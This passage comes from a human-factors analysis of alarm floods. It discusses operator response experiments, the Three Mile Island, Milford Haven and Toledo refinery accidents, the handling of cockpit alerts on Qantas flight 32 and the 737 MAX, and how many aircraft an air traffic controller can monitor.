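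If the response times include waiting, a new alarm every 20 seconds and an average response time of 26 seconds mean that an average of 1.3 alarms (26/20) are open at any moment. That count includes the one the operator is working on, so the queue is short. If alarms arrive at random, the formula that gave the waiting time for dials in the previous section splits the 26 seconds into about 13 seconds of work and 13 seconds of waiting. With the same 13 seconds of work, 15 alarms per 10 minutes would give a total of 16 or 17 seconds, close to the 19 that the operators took. So waiting could explain most of the slowdown between 15 alarms and 30, even if the operators worked just as fast on each alarm.

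Strobhar and Harvey's explanation suggests that the 26-second average is all working time. They write that the queue formed because operators had to spend more time assessing new alarms. But if the queue grew by seven alarms every ten minutes, many alarms must have waited far longer than 26 seconds, so the average can't include their full waiting time. Seven is best treated as an upper estimate. On either interpretation, the operators were close to their limit at 30 alarms per ten minutes, since even 13 seconds of work per alarm would take up two-thirds of their time.

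Operators in the experiments did nothing except respond to alarms, which Strobhar and Harvey say was deliberate because it gives the upper limit for the job. In a real control room, the operator also has to talk to field staff, follow procedures and steer the plant. In Control Design's *The Keys to Operator Performance*, Strobhar described operators with three sets of procedures in front of them because alarms were going off on three units at once. An operator who can spend only half of the time on alarms has 300 seconds for them in every ten minutes, enough for 11 or 12 alarms at 26 seconds each.

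This is close to the recommended limit of ten, so the committees' figure and the LSU results are more compatible than they first appear. The agreement is partly luck, because nobody has established that operators spend half of an upset on other work. Still, it shows that a laboratory limit of 25 or 30 can easily fall to about ten in an ordinary control room.

Operators can handle even fewer alarms when each one is harder to diagnose. If working out why a tank is filling takes five minutes, an operator can handle only two such alarms in ten minutes, which is the rate EEMUA calls manageable in steady running. No single alarm rate suits both a stopped pump and a tank with six pipes, so a plant whose alarms mostly need diagnosis should aim well below the LSU figures.

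### Reading alarms without acting on them

People can sort alarm messages much faster than they can respond to them. In the experiment by Stanton and colleagues, 45 people aged 18 to 45 watched a scrolling list of messages from a real power plant, such as a report of faulty oil pressure in a turbine's controls. For each message they clicked one of five buttons, four for particular target alarms and one for everything else. In spare moments they judged whether two rotated figures were the same, which stood in for general monitoring of the plant.

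Deleting half of the useless alarms from a list slows the rate at which alarms arrive and also raises the share that matter. To separate these effects, Stanton and his co-authors combined three rates (a message every one, four or eight seconds) with three shares of target messages (2%, 6% and 10%). Each of the nine combinations had five participants.

They scored each person on both hits and false alarms, because someone who calls every message a target will never miss one. In its usual form the score is

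0.5 + (*Y* − *X*)(1 + *Y* − *X*) / 4*Y*(1 − *X*)

where *Y* is the share of targets the person caught and *X* is the share of other messages the person wrongly called targets. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Somebody who catches 90% of the targets and wrongly picks out 5% of the rest scores 0.96.

Participants did significantly worse when messages arrived every second than when they arrived every four or eight seconds. Performance at four and eight seconds did not differ significantly. The share of messages that were targets had no significant effect at any speed. Plants measure alarm rates per ten minutes, and the three rates are equivalent to 600, 150 and 75 messages per ten minutes. Participants therefore sorted messages at 150 per ten minutes without a measurable loss, which is five times the rate at which the LSU operators fell behind.

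An earlier experiment supports the higher figure. Stanton and his co-authors cite P. D. Hollywell and E. C. Marshall, who argued in 1994 that control-room operators are comfortable with 15 messages a minute, or 150 in ten minutes, if they have nothing else to do. Control Global reports that past studies put a typical operator's limit between one and 15 alarms a minute. These findings would be less contradictory if some studies counted an alarm as handled once the operator had read it and others only once the operator had acted on it.

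The result on the share of targets needs more caution. With only 15 people at each level, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. All three levels were also low, with targets making up at most 10% of messages, so the result doesn't show what would happen if half or more of the alarms were worth attention. The participants did not work in control rooms, so they had none of the distrust that operators can develop after many false alarms. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that when people have to categorize every message as it arrives, the arrival rate matters more than whether 2% or 10% of the messages are important.

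Stanton and his co-authors note that operators rarely have to respond to each alarm as it arrives. An operator can usually let a list build up and read it later, so a fast burst is less harmful if the alarms stay visible and the plant allows time. The one-second condition is closest to a scrolling list on which old messages disappear before anyone has read them.

### Slowing down, putting off and giving up

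The experiments found that fast alarms cause operators several different problems, which start at very different alarm rates.

| What goes wrong | Lowest rate at which these experiments found it, in ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Responses become slower | 20 for students, 30 for operators |
| Minor alarms have to wait | 20 for students, 30 for operators |
| People miss or misclassify important messages | 600, for untrained people sorting messages |
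| Operators stop trusting or using the alarm system | Not tested |

The LSU operators did not answer fewer alarms as more arrived, as they would have in a true collapse. At 15 alarms per 10 minutes they could answer all 15, and at 30 they could still answer at least 23, even if each took a full 26 seconds of work. They were working at full capacity, and the remaining alarms had to wait. Delaying the least urgent work is also sensible, and it is why alarm systems have priorities.

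Delaying low-priority alarms protects the important ones only if enough alarms are low priority. Suppose an operator needs 26 seconds for each high- or medium-priority alarm and two seconds to see that a low-priority one can wait. With the mix in Buddaraju's experiment, the operator can answer every important alarm until the rate reaches about 88 alarms in ten minutes. If alarms are split evenly among high, medium and low priority, as in the students' test, the limit falls to about 33. These figures are only arithmetic, and they assume that the operator does nothing else and that the priorities are right. They suggest that labeling too many alarms as urgent removes much of the protection. The 60% of consoles that passed 100 alarms in ten minutes exceeded both limits, at least briefly.

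Sorting alarms by priority doesn't reduce the operator's load much when nearly all of them are urgent. On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010, for example, many alarms went off at once to warn of a massive inflow of explosive gas, according to Atkinson. The operator on duty, who had 18 months' experience, was overwhelmed and did not sound the general alarm before the explosion.

People also don't always protect the more important task when they are overloaded. Stanton's participants were told to put the alarm messages first, but when messages came every second, they did worse on the messages and about as well as before on the rotated figures. Stanton and colleagues tentatively concluded that overload makes performance worse in general, without narrowing attention to the main task. The LSU operators may have done better at protecting what mattered because each alarm came with its priority,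 while Stanton's participants had to read a message before they knew whether they could ignore it.

Evidence on missed urgent alarms is thin because urgent alarms are rare. At the highest rate in Buddaraju's experiment, each operator got nine high-priority alarms in an hour. Safety studies often assume that a person fails to respond properly to one alarm in ten, though Atkinson finds no real justification for this figure. If it were correct, each operator would have mishandled about one urgent alarm in that hour. An experiment with 25 people could detect a failure rate of that size but could not easily distinguish one in 100 from one in 200, a difference that could matter a great deal in a dangerous plant.

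Response times can also hide a loss of understanding, because an operator who answers every alarm on time may still be losing track of the plant. In *A guide for assessing control room operator performance using speed and accuracy*, Ikuma, Harvey and colleagues (2014) measured situation awareness, or how well people knew what was going on in the process. As workload rose, situation awareness stayed steady with a grey display and dropped sharply with a black one.

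Operators may also give up on the alarm system, and unlike the other effects, this can continue after the flood has ended. Lees' *Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, a standard handbook on industrial accidents quoted in an Energy Institute briefing (2011), describes how operators lose faith in systems with too many alarms that stay on for too long. They begin to disregard many of the signals and may even disable the devices that produce them. VanCamp likewise expects operators with an excessive alarm rate to ignore some alarms and lose their sense of urgency.

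Neither source gives a rate at which this begins, and an hour-long simulator session is too short to find one. The rate may not even be the main cause. An operator could be exhausted by thirty genuine alarms after a pump failure and still believe alarms are worth answering, but could learn to ignore them after a year of three false alarms an hour.

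## What alarm floods did in three plant accidents

Investigators partly blamed alarm floods for accidents at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in 1994 and the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in 2022. Each time, the operators lacked one fact that would have made it clear what to do, while alarms about other things kept arriving. The Toledo records are detailed enough to trace what happened to the important alarms.

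### Two valves in the wrong position

At Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped on 28 March 1979. The reactor shut itself down within seconds, but its fuel still gave off heat and needed cooling water. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A control-room light went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Water escaped through it for more than two hours. The operators also cut back the emergency cooling water, because another instrument made the system appear too full, and about half the fuel melted.

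The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident reported that more than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and that the plant had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. A relief valve had stuck open and was leaking coolant. The most useful sign of the leak was a high temperature in the pipe beyond the valve. The operators saw it, but the valve had been leaking slightly before the accident, so they did not conclude that it was stuck open.

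On the morning of 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire on the crude oil unit at the refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Staff shut down every connected unit except the catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. According to HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, the outlet valve of one vessel was shut while the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept filling the vessel until liquid escaped through the relief system into the flare line, which could not handle it. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons leaked and exploded, some five hours after the trouble started. *Flare Knockout Drum Outlet Line Rupture* (Marsh, 2020) reports that 26 people were injured. Nobody died, because few people were on site on a Sunday afternoon.

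The operators at Milford Haven could have found the problem by noticing that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. Their screens had no overview that compared the two flows, and, according to Marsh, a flood of poorly prioritized alarms overwhelmed the operator.

People who write about alarms often repeat that the operators received 275 in the last 11 minutes. Neither HSE's summary nor Marsh's gives a count, only that there were too many. The figure is equivalent to 250 alarms in ten minutes, or one every 2.4 seconds. That rate is plausible, since the Toledo console reached 281 in ten minutes, but it is unconfirmed without the alarm log or the full investigation report.

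In both accidents, the control room had false information about the position of a valve. Fewer alarms would have given the operators more time to doubt it, but would not have corrected it.

### How the Toledo refinery caught fire

The U.S. Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but does not regulate companies, published its findings in *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024). The accident involved three connected vessels:

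- The naphtha drum collects naphtha, a light and very flammable liquid, from the top of the tower that separates crude oil. The naphtha normally flows on to a treatment unit and to a gas plant.
- The absorber tower, in the gas plant, uses naphtha to clean gas that the refinery later burns.
- The fuel-gas drum receives the cleaned gas and supplies the furnaces and boilers. A bypass pipe also lets gas reach it without going through the absorber tower. Liquid in this drum is dangerous because it can put out a burner and make a furnace explode.

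One operator usually ran all of this from a single console, but two were present on the evening of the fire. One had qualified recently and had worked alone for less than a month. The other had six years' experience and had come in to help.

On the evening before, 19 September 2022, too much water built up in the naphtha drum. A new level gauge read 69% when the water started to spill into the naphtha. The old gauge would have read 100%, and nobody had told the operators about the difference. The water disturbed the units downstream. Shortly after 7 the next morning, a relief valve began opening and closing so violently that it shook the pipes around it, and field staff warned by radio that something was going to break. At 8:12 a small pipe snapped off and naphtha poured out. It did not catch fire, but staff had to shut down the treatment unit and bypass the gas plant. After that, the naphtha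 could go only to storage, through a line too small for the flow during an upset.

The crude oil tower kept running, and during the day shift its pressure passed the setting of its relief valves 11 times. The night shift arrived at about 4:30 p.m. At 4:56 an operator began cutting off the light crude oil to make less naphtha. Replacing it so quickly with heavy crude produced more naphtha at first, because the tower heated up and a surge of vapour condensed into the naphtha drum. By 5:40 the drum was 89% full. If it had overflowed, liquid could have reached a compressor and shut down another unit, so the operators opened the valve to the gas plant and used the plant as spare storage. They didn't know that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the absorber tower.

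At 6:09, naphtha began to spill from the absorber tower through the bypass pipe into the fuel-gas drum. By 6:20 it had reached the furnaces, and black smoke was coming from a stack. The operators told field staff to drain the drum as fast as they could. Several of the staff thought the liquid was a mixture of water and amine, a chemical the refinery used to clean gas. Two of them, the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey, opened valves that released it onto the ground. The vapour ignited at 6:46, and both men died of their burns. At 7:04, an operator realized where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve to the gas plant.

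### What happened to the warnings

The console recorded 3,712 alarms between 6:50 a.m. and 6:49 p.m., an average of 52 every ten minutes, or one every 12 seconds. Between 7 a.m. and 7 p.m., only two ten-minute periods had fewer than ten alarms. During the night shift, before the fire, the rate ranged from 24 to 281 alarms per ten minutes. Trained operators with no other tasks fell behind at 30 per ten minutes on the simulated pipeline.

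At least four warnings in the last hour could have helped show where the naphtha was or how dangerous the situation had become.

| Time | Warning | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5:53 p.m. | Level high in the absorber tower (two alarms) | An operator temporarily hid both alarms at 6:06 |
| 6:10 p.m. | Level high in the fuel-gas drum | An operator radioed field staff six or seven minutes later |
| 6:30 p.m. | Flow high from the gas plant to the fuel-gas drum | The alarm sounded 22 times in one minute; the CSB found no sign that anyone in the control room acted on it |
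| 6:30 p.m. | Flammable gas near the fuel-gas drum | A horn sounded outdoors, but a configuration error had disabled the alarm in the control room |

An operator saw the absorber tower alarms and hid them three minutes before the tower overflowed, so the flood did not keep them from being noticed. Since the operators were filling the tower on purpose, they probably expected a high level and learned nothing new from the alarms. With fewer other alarms, they might have had time to ask where the naphtha would go once the tower was full.

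The fuel-gas drum alarm is better evidence that the flood slowed a response. The alarm had a high priority and its own colour, yet the radio call did not come until 6:16 or 6:17 (the CSB gives both times). The console received 55 alarms from 6:10 through 6:17, about one every nine seconds. One operator told investigators of feeling "very overwhelmed" as the alarms kept coming.

Still, a faster call might not have prevented the overflow, because the operators asked for the wrong remedy. Naphtha was entering the gas plant at more than 18,700 barrels a day, the highest flow the meter could show, and the refinery's owner later estimated that the inlet valve could let through 30,000. The fuel-gas drum's drain to the flare system could remove about 9,800 barrels a day, and a drain to the sewer could remove another 15,600 if fully open. Closing the inlet valve was the reliable remedy. The alarm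 flood therefore did more harm if it kept the operators from working out where the naphtha was coming from than if it only delayed the call by a few minutes.

The high-flow alarm could have led the operators to the source. Only gas normally passed through that meter, so a very high reading suggested that something else was coming from the gas plant. This alarm was also the most frequent one in the 75 minutes before the fire. When the same message appears every 2.7 seconds, the repeats add no information, and a busy operator may take them for an instrument fault.

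Between 5:30 and 6:45 the console received 765 alarms, and the six most frequent made up 47% of them. The CSB concluded that better use of standard techniques for preventing repeats would have made the flood more manageable. The counts support this, but preventing repeats would not have ended the flood. Without those six alarms, about 404 would have been left, an average of 54 every ten minutes. The 765 alarms came from 203 different tags, the labels that identify points in the control system. If each tag had set off only one alarm, the operators would have received an average of 27 every ten minutes, which is still a flood by the usual definition, although two people sharing them would have had only 13 or 14 each.

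### Why monthly averages hid the danger

The ISA-18.2 standard recommends that a console be in flood less than about 1% of the time, measured over at least 30 days. The CSB obtained the following figures for the Toledo console.

| Period in 2022 | Alarms per hour | Share of time in flood |
|---|---|---|
| January | 4.9 | 0.2% |
| February | 5.7 | 0.3% |
| March | 8.1 | 1.3% |
| April (maintenance shutdown began) | 7.2 | 1.1% |
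| May (plant down) | 2.7 | 0.6% |
| June (plant down) | 2.4 | 0.5% |
| July (start-up) | 31.2 | 13.1% |
| August (partial shutdown and restart) | 15.4 | 3.9% |
| 19 September | 9.5 | 0.7% |
| 20 September | 254.5 | 68.8% |

According to the CSB, the console was within the ISA-18.2 targets in most of these months. That is slightly generous for the 1% target, which March and April just exceeded. The plant was down in two of the four months clearly under that target, so those two months provide little evidence about normal running.

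One percent of a 30-day month is 7.2 hours, so an operator could spend most of a shift in a severe flood while the console still met its monthly target. Even the Toledo flood would have had little effect on the monthly figures. If the 12 hours before the fire had fallen in an otherwise quiet month, the console would have been in flood for about 1.6% of the time, not much more than in March. The 3,712 alarms would have added only about five an hour to the average.

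A monthly average does not distinguish 70 separate ten-minute floods from 70 in a row. They are very different for the operator, who has time after a short flood to catch up, check the plant and brief a colleague. The average also does not show how far the rate exceeds ten alarms in ten minutes. Before the fire, the Toledo console spent about four hours above 50. According to EEMUA's guide, operators are very likely to abandon an alarm system when the rate passes 100.

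July's monthly figures were in the worst category of BP's own guidance, which called for weekly reviews and an action plan. BP also had a limit of 50 alarms for the worst ten-minute period, but only as a secondary measure. The CSB did not determine whether the refinery had followed the guidance over the long term.

Two of the CSB's seven recommendations dealt with measuring floods. The board asked ISA to add targets to its standard for how many floods occur, how long each lasts, how many alarms it contains and how high the alarm rate goes. The ISA committee responsible for the standard has begun a third revision. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), ISA said it intended to add the targets and supplied a plan and timetable. In May 2025 the board rated this response acceptable and kept the recommendation open until ISA finishes the work.

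The board's other recommendation was that the refinery, which Ohio Refining Company now runs, stop judging its alarm system by a monthly average alone. In a separate December 2024 *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the CSB reported that the company now measures floods daily as well as monthly. Its engineers review every case in which a console exceeds a set number of alarms in ten minutes. The company also carried out an alarm rationalization, which the CSB credits with a significant improvement at the console involved in the fire. The board closed the recommendation, but its summary doesn't give alarm rates from before and after the changes, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

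### Did the flood cause the accident?

The CSB found that the alarm flood contributed to the accident by distracting the operators and causing delays and errors. Its more cautious claim, that with fewer alarms the operators "might have" identified the overflow and stopped it, is easier to defend.

It is hard to tell how much the alarms contributed to the accident, mainly because the same plant faults can cause both alarms and accidents. On 20 September the crude oil tower was unstable, the naphtha had nowhere to go and a bypass was open. These conditions would have set off many alarms, and they would have made an overflow more likely even if the alarms had not affected the operators. One operator recalled that almost everything was in manual by then, so they were also manually adjusting valves that automatic controllers normally move. That work alone could have overloaded them even without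 the alarms.

An alarm flood alone is not enough to cause a disaster like the one in September, which followed a 12-hour flood. The console was in flood for about 98 hours in July, the month of the start-up, or 13.1% of the month. It was in flood for another 29 hours in August. Neither month ended in a similar disaster.

But the July floods were probably milder. Even if every alarm that month had come during a flood, the average would have been 40 per ten minutes, compared with 52 in the hours before the fire. A start-up is also planned, so operators know roughly which alarms to expect. Operators at this console got through many hours of flooding in July, but that doesn't show they could have coped with the flood on 20 September.

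An overflow in November 2019 would be a better comparison. After the refinery lost its steam supply, an operator opened the same valve to relieve the same naphtha drum, and naphtha also reached the fuel-gas drum through the bypass, but the operators found the cause and stopped the flow before any naphtha reached the furnaces. The 2022 alarm flood would be a weaker explanation if they did this during a heavy flood, and a stronger one if few alarms were sounding, but the CSB's report gives no alarm rate for the 2019 event.

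Even in the 2022 accident, an operator traced the naphtha to its source at 7:04 p.m., though the console had been flooded with alarms until at least 7. So the flood didn't make the diagnosis impossible, but by then the fire had given everyone a strong reason to check again where the fuel was coming from.

Investigators also knew which valve mattered, so they could search the 765 alarms for the few connected with the gas plant. The operators had to judge each alarm as it arrived, while trying to restore cooling to the crude oil tower. A warning that is obvious in a table of four alarms would have been much less obvious to them that night.

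Accident reports also leave out the floods that ended safely, because investigators rarely write long reports about upsets from which the plant recovers. Most of the consoles in Hewitt and Andow's survey had passed 100 alarms in ten minutes at least once. Someone who reads only accident reports will see floods before many disasters but can't tell how many similar floods ended without an accident.

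The Toledo accident had many other causes. In *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* (2024), the board's chair, Steve Owens, said that nearly everything that could go wrong did. The most important missed chance may have come in 2016, while the gas plant was still being designed, when engineers deleted an automatic control that would have closed the naphtha valve when the absorber tower became too full. If installed and working, that control would probably have stopped the overflow whether or not anyone noticed an alarm.

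The CSB's three recommendations on overfilling reflect this. It asked the refinery for automatic safeguards that don't depend on an operator, and it asked the American Petroleum Institute (API), which writes standards for the oil industry, for guidance on fuel-gas drums and on pressure vessels in general. According to the CSB's *Status Change Summary* (2024), the refinery had dealt with the vessels most closely connected with the fire but not yet with the rest. The CSB's *Board Action Report* (2026) shows that the recommendation to API on pressure vessels was still open in July 2026, though the board considered API's response acceptable.

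A good accident report can establish what the operators could see, when each alarm came, what they did about it and what else was competing for their attention. At Toledo, this evidence shows that an urgent alarm went unanswered while dozens of others arrived, and that nobody acted on another, informative alarm. It can't show how much the flood raised the chance of a fire. To estimate that, researchers would have to compare upsets of similar severity that produced different numbers of alarms, including upsets that ended safely.

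### Stopping the plant

The CSB concluded that shutting down the crude oil tower, or putting it into circulation, would probably have allowed the operators to cope with the flood. In circulation, the tower receives no new crude oil, and the oil already inside recirculates at a lower temperature. Either step would have cut off the supply of naphtha and given the operators fewer decisions to make. HSE made a similar criticism of the response at Milford Haven, where staff tried to keep the catalytic cracker running when they should have shut it down.

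Unlike the other remedies, stopping the feed slows the process itself. Better priorities help an operator choose among 50 alarms, but the plant keeps changing in the meantime. An operator who stops the feed early enough can look for the cause without facing a new problem every few minutes.

Shutting down during an alarm flood works only if the plant is safe when it stops. The reactor at Three Mile Island shut down almost at once, but the operators still had to cool the fuel, and they lost control of the cooling over the next few hours. Stopping also sets off more alarms, because many readings leave their normal range together, and the plant must later start up again. The refinery had 98 hours of alarm flooding in July, a month when it was restarting. Shutting down at every flood would add hazardous start-ups, so the decision depends on how badly the process is behaving as well as on the alarm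 rate.

Some of the Toledo refinery's written procedures allowed any qualified operator to shut a unit down in unsafe conditions. But one operator told investigators that the evening's events had seemed like a "normal upset" that they could get under control. The person in charge of the control room ordered the furnaces and boilers shut down at 6:27, after naphtha had been reaching them for several minutes. Operators who are too busy to find the cause of a problem may also be too busy to notice that they should stop looking and shut the plant down.

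However, overload doesn't explain why the refinery kept running that afternoon. Between about 3 and 4 p.m., managers and engineers met away from the console and its alarms to discuss the tower. They considered shutdown and circulation but decided against both, although the tower had already exceeded its pressure limit eight times. One attendee wrote an email summarizing the meeting but never sent it, and the CSB found no evidence that the night shift heard what the group had agreed.

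Both failures are reasons to decide in advance when to stop. The CSB recommended that the refinery write guidance on when an upset is too difficult to manage, and a clear procedure by which any employee can stop unsafe work. In a *Board Action Report* (2025), Steven Messer, the board's acting general counsel, recorded that the company had met the first recommendation through several new and revised policies. In a second memo, Messer described the stop-work procedure, which the company wrote with the help of union representatives and now teaches to employees and contractors, with a refresher every two years. The board closed both recommendations in May 2025.

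The refinery also has a new procedure for loss of cooling in the crude oil tower, which sets out when staff must shut the tower down or put it into circulation. The CSB compared this procedure with the pressure records from 20 September and found that it would have required staff to do one or the other before noon, more than four hours before the night shift arrived.

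## Flight decks, air traffic control and drone supervision

Pilots can't stop an aircraft in mid-air the way operators can stop the feed to a refinery, so flight-deck designers have worked hard at sorting alarms that arrive together. Air traffic controllers and drone supervisors more often face small demands from many aircraft than a burst of alarms from one. Their managers can also decide in advance how many aircraft each person handles.

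### How an airliner sorts its warnings

The Airbus A380's electronic centralised aircraft monitoring (ECAM) checks the aircraft's systems and shows the crew each fault with the steps for dealing with it. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) describes ECAM's three alert levels in *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013).

| Level | Meaning | Signal | What the crew should do |
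|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | The fault affects the safety of the aircraft | Red, with a sound | Respond immediately |
| 2 | Something is abnormal | Amber, with a different sound | Take note, then act |
| 1 | A system is degraded | Amber, no sound | Take note |

When several faults occur together, ECAM displays the procedure for the most important one first. The crew finish it before moving on, unless a more urgent fault interrupts them. Less important messages may not be visible at first because the procedures ahead of them fill the screen.

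ECAM also suppresses many alerts when a distraction would be dangerous, such as during take-off and landing. It divides a flight into 12 phases, and the rules for suppressing alerts differ by phase.

The pilot who isn't flying reads each step of a procedure aloud, carries it out and marks it as done. For some switches, both pilots must agree that they have the right one before either touches it. After the last procedure, a status page lists the systems that no longer work and anything the crew must still do before landing.

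### Fifty minutes of messages on Qantas flight 32

On 4 November 2010, a turbine disc burst in one of the four engines of a Qantas A380 about four minutes after take-off from Singapore, with 469 people on board. Debris tore into the left wing and damaged the fuel, hydraulic and electrical systems. The aircraft's monitoring system, ECAM, displayed an engine overheat warning, soon followed by many other messages. According to Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response*, press reports put the number at more than 50.

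The captain flew, mostly on autopilot, while the first officer worked through the messages. The crew considered returning at once, but the aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they asked air traffic control for somewhere to circle for about 30 minutes. The initial procedures took about 50 minutes. The ATSB reconstructed the sequence from the aircraft's data.

| Minutes after the first message | Event |
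|---|---|
| 9 | The crew start checking whether ECAM itself is working |
| 17 | The aircraft enters the holding pattern |
| 36 | The crew reach the end of the message list and start reading the status page |
| 44 | They start the auxiliary power unit to try to restore electrical power |
| 73 | They have completed all required actions by now and prepare to land |
| 106 | The aircraft touches down |

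If there were 50 messages, the crew spent an average of about 44 seconds on each. The slowest average in the pipeline experiments was 26 seconds per alarm. The comparison is rough, because an A380 message can come with a long procedure and some procedures came up more than once. The crew were also deliberately careful, and at one point kept the fuel system page open for eight minutes because they wanted to understand the damage before moving any fuel.

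Even with ECAM ranking the messages, the crew had to use their own judgment. One message reported a problem in a hydraulic system powered by the two right-wing engines, although all the damage seemed to be on the left. The crew wondered whether ECAM was faulty, but after checking the message against other displays, they decided to trust it. Airbus later confirmed that every message reflected a real condition. The crew also chose not to transfer any more fuel, because they doubted that the fuel system was intact.

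Five pilots were on the flight deck: the captain, the first officer, a relief pilot, a check captain in training and that captain's supervisor. The relief pilot went into the cabin and saw fuel streaming from the left wing, and the supervisor helped with announcements to the passengers. The ATSB thought two pilots would probably have managed in much the same way, though they might have stayed in the air longer or dropped some less important tasks. Nobody tested this judgement, but it is consistent with one person working through the list.

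The extra time probably mattered more than the extra people. The aircraft flew steadily enough for the crew to spend over an hour finding out what still worked and calculating whether the runway was long enough. They stopped about 150 metres before its end. If the aircraft had been hard to control or a large fire had broken out, they could not have spent 50 minutes working through a list, however well ECAM had ordered it.

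### A few alerts on the Boeing 737 MAX

Two crews with far fewer alerts lost their aircraft, both 737 MAXs. A Lion Air flight crashed off Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a left-side sensor gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This activated MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down. If the pilots corrected this with the electric trim switches, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later. During the Lion Air flight, this happened more than 20 times in six minutes.

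The same sensor fault made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the left and right instruments showed different speeds and altitudes. None of the alerts named the correct checklist, the one for a runaway stabilizer (the movable surface on the tail), in which pilots switch off the stabilizer's electric motor.

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, found that Boeing's safety assessment assumed pilots would readily recognize an unwanted movement of the stabilizer, counter it at once and follow the right procedure from memory. Federal Aviation Administration guidance allowed such assumptions. Boeing also had pilots test the failure in a simulator, but the simulator reproduced only the stabilizer's movement, not the false sensor reading. The pilots therefore did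 not have to interpret a shaking control column and disagreeing instruments at the same time.

The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several simultaneous alerts would affect pilots' responses. It compared the two flights that crashed with the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same fault. Each crew responded differently, and none did what Boeing had assumed.

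On the earlier Lion Air flight, the captain switched off the stabilizer motor, switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. The crew went through three checklists and landed safely. A third pilot was travelling in the cockpit, but one flight isn't enough evidence to tell how much that helped.

The Ethiopian crew also found the right switches, but by then the nose was so far down that they had to keep pulling hard on the controls. The data suggest that someone turned the motor back on about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. Confusion from the alerts therefore explains only part of that accident. The three flights show that Boeing had tested an easier problem than the crews faced, but they can't show how much better the pilots would have done with fewer alerts. The NTSB was also working from preliminary reports on both crashes.

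The number of messages is a poor guide to how much trouble a crew is in. The crew of Qantas flight 32 received perhaps ten times as many as either 737 crew, but they had time, and each message came with a relevant procedure. The 737 crews had to work out which procedure applied while their aircraft kept pitching down.

In seven recommendations to the FAA, the NTSB asked that manufacturers consider every alert that could accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond correctly. It also asked for better methods of checking such assumptions and for systems that point pilots to the most urgent action.

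Regulators and the US Congress have since made several changes:

- In November 2020, the FAA let the 737 MAX fly again with software that compares the sensors on both sides, pushes the nose down only once per event and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the control column. The FAA also required revised checklists and new training.
- In January 2021, the European Union's regulator also allowed crews to disable a column that is shaking for no reason, so that it stops distracting them.
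- A US law of December 2020 gave manufacturers two years, after which the FAA could no longer certify an airliner unless its alerting system helps the crew to decide what to deal with first. Congress exempted two unfinished versions of the 737 MAX in December 2022. In return, it required an additional check on the angle reading and a way to silence false stall and overspeed warnings, with a deadline for refitting older 737 MAX aircraft that depends on when the FAA certifies the largest version.
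- In August 2024, the FAA rewrote its general rule on system safety assessments, mainly to deal with failures that stay hidden until a second one occurs.

These measures remove some false warnings and make the remaining ones easier to rank. They don't set a maximum number of simultaneous alerts, and the 737 accidents suggest that such a number would be hard to justify.

### How many aircraft can a controller watch?

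An air traffic controller's most important task is to keep aircraft apart. At high altitude, two aircraft are in conflict if their paths will bring them within five nautical miles of each other while they are less than 1,000 feet apart in height. A conflict is a property of a pair, and the number of pairs among *n* aircraft is

*n*(*n* − 1) / 2

Eleven aircraft make 55 pairs and 17 make 136, so when traffic grows by about half, the number of pairs rises to about two and a half times what it was. Controllers don't check every pair. Rules of the air help, for example by giving eastbound and westbound aircraft different altitudes. Experienced controllers also group aircraft into familiar patterns, as the plant operators in earlier sections grouped alarms.

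In an experiment published in 2001, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman had certified controllers handle simulated traffic averaging 11 or 17 aircraft under a proposed system called Free Flight, in which pilots choose their own routes and keep themselves apart. In half of the runs the controllers found and resolved conflicts, and in the other half they only clicked a button to report each one. *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, a summary of the experiment, reports that the controllers missed 15% of the conflicts with 11 aircraft and 65% with 17.

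The number of conflicts the controllers missed did not differ significantly between controlling the traffic and only monitoring it, but they were slower to notice the others when monitoring. On average, they reported a conflict 251 seconds ahead when controlling and 197 seconds ahead when monitoring. The difference came entirely from heavy traffic, where monitoring delayed detection by almost two minutes. Directing aircraft requires keeping track of where each is going, which presumably helps controllers spot the next conflict.

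A miss rate of 65% would be disastrous in a real control centre, but the controllers were new to Free Flight, which took away the fixed routes they normally rely on. Remington, Johnston and colleagues (2000) ran the four experiments in *Visual Search in Complex Displays* out of concern that less regular traffic would make it harder for controllers to keep track of the situation. The rise from 15% to 65% is therefore good evidence that more aircraft made the task harder, but poor evidence of how many aircraft a controller can handle on ordinary routes.

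Duley, Masalonis and colleagues (2001) also varied the amount of traffic under simulated Free Flight. When traffic was heavy, controllers missed more conflicts and detected others later. They also took longer to accept aircraft from neighbouring controllers when conflicts were present, apparently because they gave the conflicts priority.

A smaller increase in more conventional traffic had a smaller effect. Claudatos (2018), in *The Effect of Automating Routine Tasks on Air Traffic Controller Conflict Detection*, analysed data from a NASA simulation in which eight retired controllers each worked four one-hour runs. The controllers marked conflicts but did not resolve them. In two of the runs they also greeted arriving aircraft by radio and handed departing ones to the next controller, and in the other two the software did this. The last column is estimated from the average number of conflicts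 in each run.

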